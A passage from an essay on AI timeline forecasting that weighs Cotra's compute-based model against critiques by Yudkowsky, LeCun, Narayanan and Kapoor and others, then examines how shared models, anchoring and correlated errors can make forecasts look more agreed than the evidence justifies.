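Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote his objection to Cotra's model as an imaginary argument with forecasters from 1988 onwards. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Supercomputers reached that speed around then, but nobody had built human-level AI. In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph, and a forecaster who doesn't know both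 of the others can't reliably predict the date.

Cotra's model includes a rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation required. Yudkowsky thinks researchers will instead switch to methods that use computation differently, rather than make the training she imagines more efficient. He tests her assumption on the past. If the requirement halves every two or three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using 50 times as much computation. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The leading entry in a 2007 machine-learning contest averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting more computation into a single model.

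Part of the absurdity comes from Cotra's low rate. At the threefold yearly gain measured since 2020, 15 years of progress would amount to a factor of about 14 million. But no factor is large enough if the old method can't use the extra computation at all.

Yudkowsky's view passes the response-to-news test for hardware. He agrees that AI arrives when the computing power available meets the computing power required, so cheaper chips should bring his date forward too. His view fails the test for discoveries. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. In Cotra's spreadsheet, better algorithms reduce each requirement only gradually, and by at most five orders of magnitude. A user who heard about a much better method would have to change the requirement by hand, after the discovery that the forecast was supposed to anticipate had already happened.

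Cotra and Karnofsky didn't assume that the first transformative AI would come from current methods. They argued that if a known but expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will take it or will already have found a cheaper one, so the compute-based model gives a rough upper bound on the date transformative AI arrives. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes the known route works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, while Karnofsky thought something close to it would probably be enough for transformative AI. They disagreed about a single probability, that the known route works, which later events could shift.

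Developments up to 2026 have mostly favoured Karnofsky's view. Astral Codex Ten finds no paradigm change by then of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The scaling laws have mostly held, and the largest surprise, the gain around 2024 from letting models think for longer, was modest on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would find something better, and so far deep learning seems to be succeeding sooner.

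He also did better than this verdict suggests. In the essay, he wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut computing costs by more than half every two years. The measured halving time was less than eight months. Many small improvements seem to have produced the faster decline he expected from a new idea, and a user of Cotra's model could have represented those improvements by changing one number, the halving time.

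The two sides also interpret the same history differently. In the 2023 debate *AI Timelines*, Cotra said that Moravec was looking "super good" because he had at least tied progress to computation. Erdil pointed out that if AI arrived around 2037, as Cotra expected, it would have taken 49 years instead of the 22 Moravec predicted, an error of about a factor of two.

### A dead end or a slow road

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, thinks AI needs "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors and predict the consequences of actions. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that an industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the bet that large language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind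 has also expressed doubts, saying at Davos in January that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

If Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, no training requirement can represent his view, because any finite number implies that enough computation would suffice. But Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports a milder statement from June, when he said that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". A high requirement represents that view fairly well, because more computation would speed up a slow path. A modeller would have to ask LeCun which he meant before entering anything on his behalf.

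News of AI's progress at programming would change LeCun's views much less than it changes the AI Futures Project's. He told Wired that language models were becoming really good at writing code, but that this would not lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He made the same distinction to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, where he readily agreed that the models are useful and have a market.

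LeCun could therefore accept the project's date for an Automated Coder (AC) and reject everything the model projects after it. This makes the fast progress in AI coding up to 2026 weak evidence against his view. That progress might still matter indirectly, if AI that writes all of a company's code helps its researchers find the method he thinks is missing. Cotra made a similar argument in 2023. She doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar skills as flexibly as people do, but thought AI trained directly on machine-learning engineering could speed up research anyway. In that case, the weakness LeCun points to would be real but would not delay human-level AI much.

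Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn as a brain does, contributed the post "Brain-inspired AGI and the 'lifetime anchor'" to the debate that Aldred collected. If what researchers lack is the brain's way of learning, AI might need only a modest amount of computation, since a brain learns with one lifetime's worth. Someone who believes this would naturally put all the weight on Cotra's lifetime anchor. If her other inputs stay the same, the median requirement becomes affordable around 2028.

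The forecast date is when the training run becomes affordable, and it could pass without anyone knowing what to run. After that, cheaper chips would matter much less, while a discovery about how the brain learns could immediately change the forecast. Comparing this view with LeCun's by inputs alone could mislead, because two people who both think a learning method is missing could enter opposite extremes. One might enter an enormous compute requirement for current methods, and the other a small requirement for the method they expect to replace them.

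### When the outside world sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look outside the laboratory for the limit on AI progress. Cotra and Narayanan discuss why in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to let these systems fail in real conditions to learn from the failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the systems still have bugs.

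Adding a delay for adoption to a compute-based model does not capture the view that AI's economic impact depends on experience that takes a fixed time to gather. Suppose AI becomes capable in 10 years and adoption takes another 20, so the impact arrives in 30. If compute grows twice as fast, the model predicts capable AI in 5 years and the impact in 25. But if gathering experience takes 30 years however fast chips improve, the impact should still arrive in 30.

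A model faithful to this view would have to make capability depend on use, with each deployment producing the experience needed for the next. Changing an input to Davidson's model wouldn't achieve this, because companies in the model put every new AI to work immediately. The speed limit matters more for some milestones than for others. A company that uses AI to write its own code can test the AI internally, so someone could share Kokotajlo's date for AC and still expect automating the rest of the economy to take decades.

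In early 2025, in a comment under *AI Timelines*, Cotra wrote that many sceptics, including those at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, had told her that people wouldn't use AI because it was too unreliable and risky. This matched her experience, as she had expected to have a useful assistant for booking flights and restaurants by then, and didn't. Meanwhile, AI agents were mastering programming benchmarks in 12 to 18 months. She had expected this to take two or three years.

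She said that if both the assistants and the fast benchmark results had arrived, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. He gave the missing assistants almost no weight, because he expected AI companies to automate their own research without waiting for consumers. Compute growth explains neither observation, so a compute-based model can't be used to weigh one against the other. By 2026 Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year, which supports Kokotajlo's view of how quickly programmers would adopt AI but is much weaker evidence about everyone else.

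### What the 2023 debate could put in orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo and Cotra could state much of their disagreement in terms of compute. Kokotajlo thought an AI could learn mainly from short tasks, such as predicting the next moment in 100 trillion pieces of data, with perhaps 100 million examples of million-second tasks. He doubted that 10 years and four orders of magnitude of training separated GPT-4 from an AI that could do a remote engineer's job at ten times the speed. Cotra replied that four orders of magnitude was less than two GPT generations, which seemed about right to her.

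They also connected the dates to the supply of compute. Companies could still expand training quickly by spending more on existing chips, but within a few years they would need new data centres and chip factories. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before that point, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. A small difference in the estimated training requirement can move a lot of probability from one side of that point to the other, which makes the dates look further apart than the underlying views.

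Other considerations were harder to convert into compute. Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated how long it takes to turn a capable model into a working product, but said this added a few years and didn't double the required OOMs. He thought this tedious work, and the companies' willingness to do it, might well be the bottleneck for the next five years. He also thought the other two were treating unexpected delays as a multiplier on the whole forecast, whereas he would add about three years.

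The response-to-news test distinguishes these two ways of handling delays. Suppose the model's estimate is 18 years and a forecaster wants 21. Adding three years and multiplying by 7/6 both give 21. If growth then doubles and the model's estimate falls to 9 years, adding three years gives 12, while multiplying by 7/6 gives 10.5.

Erdil made one prediction in terms of compute. In his median scenario, the largest training runs reach 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP within 5 to 10 years and then run into supply constraints, and even 10^30 FLOP isn't enough to replace people in most jobs. He expected AI to be very good at some things and to fail bizarrely at others. But he couldn't say which of the three requirements would be enough, because his main worry was that all of them were missing something. Cotra argued that the success of scaling so far should have made him more confident in compute-based models.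 He answered that he would expect more compute to give interesting results even if it could never reach human-level AI, so those results were only weak evidence that it could.

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario and asked the other forecasters how each stage would change their probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. The scenario was a thought experiment that ran about a year faster than his median forecast. In effect, the forecasters ran the response-to-news test on themselves.

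| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A larger model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Developers train it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A still larger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat it as a coworker, and it reportedly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
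| 5. AI does basically all of its company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The forecasters still disagree widely at stage 4, but they responded to the news in similar ways. Over the first four stages, Kokotajlo's odds on AGI rose ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's nearly sevenfold. Most of the gap at stage 4 comes from the difference in their initial odds.

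At stage 5, the odds roughly double for Kokotajlo and Cotra and rise more than fortyfold for Erdil. Part of this difference, which looks like the crux, came from a misunderstanding. Erdil had taken "doing all the work" to include running the company. He said that if the AI could do only the research, he might raise his probability slightly or not at all. His answer would then have stayed near 30%, while Kokotajlo's was 95%. Kokotajlo and Erdil therefore disagreed about whether AI that automates AI research can soon do everything else, but the table doesn't show this because it lists 95% for both.

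Erdil was also asked how he would react if an AI trained on some kinds of video game, such as platform games and point-and-click adventures, became decent at a first-person shooter within about an hour of play. He said he would probably move substantially towards the others' timelines. Cotra would also expect faster progress, but Kokotajlo didn't consider this kind of learning a crux. No input in Cotra's spreadsheet measures how well AI transfers skills to unfamiliar tasks.

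### Adding the missing piece

Modellers can reply that if a model leaves something out, someone should add it. This has worked before. In the debate, Kokotajlo recalled having to guess how much AI would speed up research because Cotra's model left it out. He said that he and Cotra stopped disagreeing about this after Davidson added it. Cotra noted that she had changed her mind about long-horizon training at the same time, so the new equations may be only part of the reason.

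For people who think a method is missing, the simplest addition is a yearly chance of discovering it. If *q* is the probability that current methods are enough, and *C*(*t*) is the compute-based forecast, then

> P(by year *t*) = *q* × *C*(*t*) + (1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ]

where *h* is the chance of discovery in any one year and *t* is the number of years from now. (This assumes that the new method is affordable as soon as someone finds it.) Faster growth in compute now affects only the first part of the forecast, as it should. A forecaster who rejects the second part can set *q* to 1, and someone who thinks language models are a dead end can set it to 0.

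Erdil's view fits this equation well. He gives even odds that models like Davidson's are right, which suggests a *q* of 0.5. Suppose *C*(*t*), the distribution if they are right, is lognormal with Cotra's median of 13 years, and *h* is 0.5%. If the distribution is wide enough to put the combined median at 40 years, the equation gives a 38% chance of a wait longer than 75 years and a 22% chance of one longer than 175, compared with Erdil's own figures of a third and a fifth. Raising *q* to 0.6 lowers the combined median to about 29 years.

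The fit isn't strong evidence for the equation, because two of its inputs were chosen to match his three figures. But it shows that his forecast was more coherent than "40 years because something might go wrong" suggests. He would still have to judge how far a new benchmark result should move *q*, because the equation doesn't determine that.

Although *h* lets a user represent the view, evidence for its value is scarce too. Yudkowsky's essay describes two major changes in how AI uses computing power, from programs that search through chess moves to statistical learning, and then to very large neural networks. Two changes in roughly 50 years suggest a rate of about 4% a year and a median wait of 17 years for the next. But with only two events, anything from 0.5% to 14% is plausible, which puts the median between about 5 and 140 years. The next change might also fall short of human-level AI,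 as the earlier ones did when they arrived.

An adoption model would have more data, since researchers can observe how long firms take to start using AI and how quickly its failures become rarer. It would need many more inputs, because hospitals, airlines and software companies adopt technology at different speeds. A transfer model would need an agreed measure of how unfamiliar a task is and an estimate of how much transfer each job requires. Each new input doubles the number of runs needed to divide a disagreement fairly among all the inputs. People who reject an addition also need a neutral setting that switches it off. Neither Erdil's worry about unknown omissions nor a reserve for unlisted structures can be given its own equation.

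### Views that come without a date

Kokotajlo asked Erdil why engineering would take another 30 years after 2030: "Why 30 years and not 300? Indeed, why not 3?" Erdil said he was giving the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. Such odds are hard to dispute, and a view without numbers is even harder to dispute. Astral Codex Ten noted that Yudkowsky offered few numbers, apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. His essay explains this reluctance by noting that people expected aircraft and nuclear weapons, but some thought they were 50 years away when they were two years away. He advises planning for no more than two years' warning.

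Refusing to give a date can be right, and forcing someone to give one would only add false precision to the comparison, but refusing removes the usual way of being proved wrong. Yudkowsky himself recommends that people whose models differ look for an accessible test on which their predictions differ. His suspicion that GPT would level off was such a test, although he stated it for the exact architecture of the time, and later systems also changed how they were trained. LeCun's claim is harder to check. He told an audience in June 2026 that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", but most forecasters with explicit models would have agreed.

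Erdil, who based his forecast on intuition, gave the clearest intermediate predictions. In his 2023 median scenario, individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year after ten years, and AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five. By early 2025, a commenter on the debate had pointed out that OpenAI earned $4 billion in 2024 and was on course for about $30 billion in 2026. The commenter also expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2025, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that July.

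Erdil responded by cutting his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He thought progress on agency and on staying coherent over long tasks was still roughly on trend, so he didn't cut it by the factor of two or three that revenue and mathematics would have suggested. He tracked these abilities separately, and the ones he thought were holding AI back had surprised him least. A compute-based model represents all of them with one quantity, effective compute.

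## How a common model can bias forecasts and overstate agreement

People usually turn to a shared model because they disagree, but using one can make their forecasts agree more closely than the evidence justifies.

Suppose three people open a playground whose default settings give 2034. One would have guessed that AI needs 10^36 FLOP, but enters 10^34 after seeing the default of 10^32. This is anchoring, in which people shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. None of the three has studied algorithmic progress, so they all keep the default rate of progress, and if it is too low, all their dates will be too late. The other two trust the model over their own guesses and report 2034. A reader may count these as two separate opinions, although both come from the same calculation.

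The reader correctly counts how many people forecast 2034 but mistakenly treats their forecasts as separate evidence. This error differs from what psychologists call the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view.

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress in every run would shift all the dates in the same direction, revealing the shared error. Asking forecasters for their dates before they open the playground would reveal who took their date from it. Anchoring is harder to detect, because someone who enters 10^34 may sincerely believe that figure.

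### What experiments show about anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The 20-point difference between the median answers was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers.

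Expertise doesn't remove the anchoring effect. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave experienced German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them set the prosecutor's demand, in months, by throwing dice loaded to show either 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, so the difference in sentences was about 42% of the difference in demands, even though the participants had seen the demand come from a dice roll.

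If 40% of the difference between a playground's default values also carried over to users' estimates, two versions with defaults of 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP would lead to estimates two orders of magnitude (OOMs) apart. At growth of 0.5 OOM a year, the resulting forecasts would differ by four years.

Unlike a dice roll, a default reflects the modellers' reasoning, so a visitor who knows little about training requirements should move some way towards it. To separate this learning from anchoring, someone would have to show visitors randomly chosen defaults and compare what they enter. The AI Futures Project's posts about its playground don't report such an experiment, so they give no estimate of how strongly its defaults influence visitors.

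Related evidence suggests that experts' forecasts about AI are easy to move. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose answers changed greatly depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability. The median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The survey didn't test anchoring, but people whose answers depend this much on the question probably don't have estimates firm enough to keep them from anchoring on a model's defaults.

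### A range that lasted for decades

Climate science has an older example of an estimate that did not change. In 1979 an American report put climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and later international assessments kept that range. In 1998 van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that the range had become an anchor. Although the science behind it had changed a great deal in two decades, they argued, scientists had adjusted their reasons for the range and their interpretation of it instead of the numbers. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, describes their work as a study of a particularly stable boundary object, meaning something scientists and policymakers can both work with even if they understand it differently.

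A stable range makes planning easier, but Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the UN climate panel's emphasis on consensus had anchored policymakers on the numbers for expected outcomes. More extreme possibilities, which a consensus may leave out or play down, then got too little attention. Van der Sluijs (2010) similarly complained that the search for consensus gives too little exposure to scientific and political dissent, and that it had held back political debate about climate change in the Netherlands.

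These arguments rely on history and have no comparison group, and a number can also stay the same because it is right. In 2021 the UN panel narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C, entirely within the old one, which suggests the old range was about right even if it anchored later estimates.

Climate scientists have also studied shared error. Many climate models contain some of the same code, and several come from the same research centre. Pennell and Reichler (2011) compared how well 24 of them reproduced the climate of the twentieth century and found that the models made similar mistakes. The 24 models were therefore worth far fewer than 24 independent ones. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

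> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates.

| Correlation between errors | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | 24 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.7, going from 3 estimates to 24 adds almost nothing.

Users of the same timeline model have this problem too. Anyone who changed only the training requirement in Cotra's spreadsheet kept her underestimate of algorithmic progress. The equations can also cause shared errors. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model estimated the current rate of progress as if AI were not yet helping researchers. AI Futures Project replaced this approximation because it was becoming less accurate and would have made the forecasts too early. Because the approximation was in the code, three authors could have entered different inputs and still all been too early for the same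 reason.

### How far did Cotra's report shape Open Philanthropy's views?

Yudkowsky thinks one model's date strongly influenced a whole field. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he claimed that beliefs like Cotra's median of 30 years had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and that the organisation had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that her report represented their views, and that his own institute should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those views. He asked insiders to correct him with evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT, and said that tolerance of internal dissent wouldn't count.

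A researcher who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020. But the researcher thought this view had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders want to act on the scenarios where AI comes soon, which are easier to influence. The researcher also remembered asking an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs.

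The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 also replied. In late 2021 this person put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and thought those odds were more than enough to justify urgent action. This person had spent considerable time asking what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained, and argued that a funder can make good decisions with a mediocre forecast.

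Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He thought grantees know what a funder wants to hear, whatever its staff intend, and that a funder who considers AI distant will get papers that do more harm than good. He said he probably wouldn't have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled Cotra's estimate obviously wrong but possibly worth building on.

The best evidence about funding is from 2016, before the report, when Karnofsky wrote that he put the chance of advanced AI by 2036 above 10% and that this was important to how highly he prioritised the risk. The 2021 figure had the same lower bound, so Cotra's report can't have been the source of this belief and doesn't seem to have changed it much. Her date may have had more influence on people outside the organisation. The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy said that some communities had deferred to it a lot, more because of its reputation for good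 thinking than because of its money, and that people tend to underestimate how much they defer. But we can't tell from recollections from 2025 how many readers adopted 2050 from the report and how many already believed something similar.

Some people who expected AI earlier also kept quiet. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. They took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly, because they feared convincing others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. In the same discussion on a second forum, the philosopher William MacAskill remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. If these memories are right, the published median made the group look more united around a late date than it was.

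### How far should a user follow the model?

Commenters disagreed about whether a "kind of crazy" argument should change anyone's forecast if it is the best one available. The researcher who had defended Open Philanthropy thought it could justify a large change, because most people start with very vague opinions about AI timelines. Another commenter replied that there will be crazy arguments for every possible date, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050.

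Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will arrive around 2050, then reads a convincing model that points to 2050. If such a model is five times as likely to exist when the date is right as when it is wrong, then by Bayes' rule the 20% should become 56%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the 20% should become 23%. A wheel of fortune is equally likely to land on a date whether the date is right or wrong, so any change in the forecast after seeing the result is anchoring. The two commenters ended up mostly agreeing on this principle, but the researcher thought the biological anchors method had a reasonable chance of being a good general framework, and that "crazy" had therefore been too strong a label.

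Kokotajlo faced this choice in December 2025, when he noticed that his own model, the AI Futures Model, gave later dates than his intuition suggested. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong, moved his forecast later, and wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". He did so even though he had learned to trust his intuition somewhat over the previous decade, partly because his largely intuitive 2021 forecast of 2026 had held up well.

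Daniel Kokotajlo may have been sensible to adopt the AI Futures Model's date over his own intuition, since a calculation can include more considerations than a hunch can. But many of the model's inputs were his own guesses, so he was choosing between his intuition about the date and his intuitions about the inputs. Once he had adopted the model's date, his forecast was no longer separate evidence for it. Someone who cited both the model and Kokotajlo for late 2029 would have been counting almost the same evidence twice.

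### Three anchors and one date

By August 2026 the project had three anchors for the Automated Coder (AC): time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently". He explained that he had only guessed the inputs and hadn't worked out the results in his head. The forecasters acknowledged that they might still have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

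Avoiding the arithmetic doesn't make the guesses independent. For each anchor, Kokotajlo had to imagine AC arriving and estimate the time horizon, uplift or revenue at that point. Someone who already expects AC in 2028 can base all three estimates on their picture of the AI industry that year. A rough idea of what an AI company might earn in 2028 is enough to produce a revenue target that gives 2028 as the forecast.

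The forecasts are also linked because Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland on the doubling time for uplift. If Lifland formed his opinion after seeing the simple model's results, those results may have influenced Kokotajlo's input too.

The anchors also share data and equations. Each one sets how much effective compute AC requires, but the date also depends on how quickly effective compute grows, and all three use the same projections for that. Suppose the three anchors put AC 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 years away. If a chip shortage then cut the growth of effective compute by a third, the waits would become about 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2 years. The three estimates are close together in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence about whether the shortage will happen. If Halstead is right that the projections understate future investment, all three dates are probably too late.

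The agreement is still some evidence, because METR's timed tasks, surveys of programmers and company accounts can mislead in different ways. If METR's tasks were a bad guide to real programming, for example, there would be no particular reason for a forecast based on revenue to give the same year. The three anchors are better evidence than one, but weaker evidence than three forecasts by people who worked separately. The comparison with *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo helped write, is even weaker evidence.

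### Remedies

One remedy is to have forecasters write down their dates and inputs before they see a model's defaults, its results or one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) tested part of this idea with 144 students, who repeatedly estimated factual quantities. When the students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group was no more accurate. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the experts' forecasts of the cost of training runs got worse after the experts talked to the superforecasters.

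Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, ran an exercise of this kind in 2017, which he described in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for artificial general intelligence (AGI) without seeing one another's. The eight median dates, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these dates was 2034, and removing any one person's answer would not change it. A published consensus of 2034 would have hidden that the dates spanned 55 years.

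Even these forecasts weren't fully independent. The participants were colleagues, and MacAskill remembers that leading researchers were arguing for five-year timelines at about that time. Hiding the answers stops people from copying each other during the exercise, but it doesn't remove the influence of conversations they had beforehand.

With a playground, forecasters would record a date, run the model, revise the date and publish both dates. Someone who starts at 2045, sees the model's default of 2034 and ends at 2038 has moved 7 of the 11 years towards the model. Readers can then ask what the forecaster learned that justified the change. People who can't reveal their forecast could publish a hash of it, a short code computed from a document, as one commenter suggested in Yudkowsky's discussion. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents if the document is long enough to be hard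 to guess, but it lets the forecaster prove later that they haven't changed the document.

Another remedy is to build several models separately. This protects against a bug in one set of equations, as long as the modellers don't borrow one another's inputs. METR's simplified model, for instance, has different equations from the AI Futures Model but uses much of that model's projection of future computation. An easier version would be to give each of the project's three anchors to a different forecaster, who would choose the inputs without knowing the other dates.

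But forecasters who work separately can make the same mistake, even without a common model. Yudkowsky suggested that the tournament's superforecasters had underestimated AI because they sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected far cheaper training runs than Cotra had publicly forecast, so they clearly weren't copying her. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts from a different company, and those were also too low. Progress also surprised the forecasters he consulted who specialised in AI. Yudkowsky partly accepted the simpler explanation that most people underestimated AI in the early 2020s.

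Forecasters can also publish their final views beside the model's results, as the AI Futures Project does. This doesn't prevent anchoring, because they have already seen the results, but it lets readers see how much each forecast adds. In December 2025, Lifland gave a later AC date than the model did, so readers could tell that he had reasons the model didn't include. Kokotajlo's date in August 2026 was so close to the model's that the two are nearly one forecast. If Open Philanthropy had published its staff's own dates beside Cotra's 2050, readers could tell much more easily how many of them shared her view, although staff who wanted to keep their short timelines confidential might have declined to take part.
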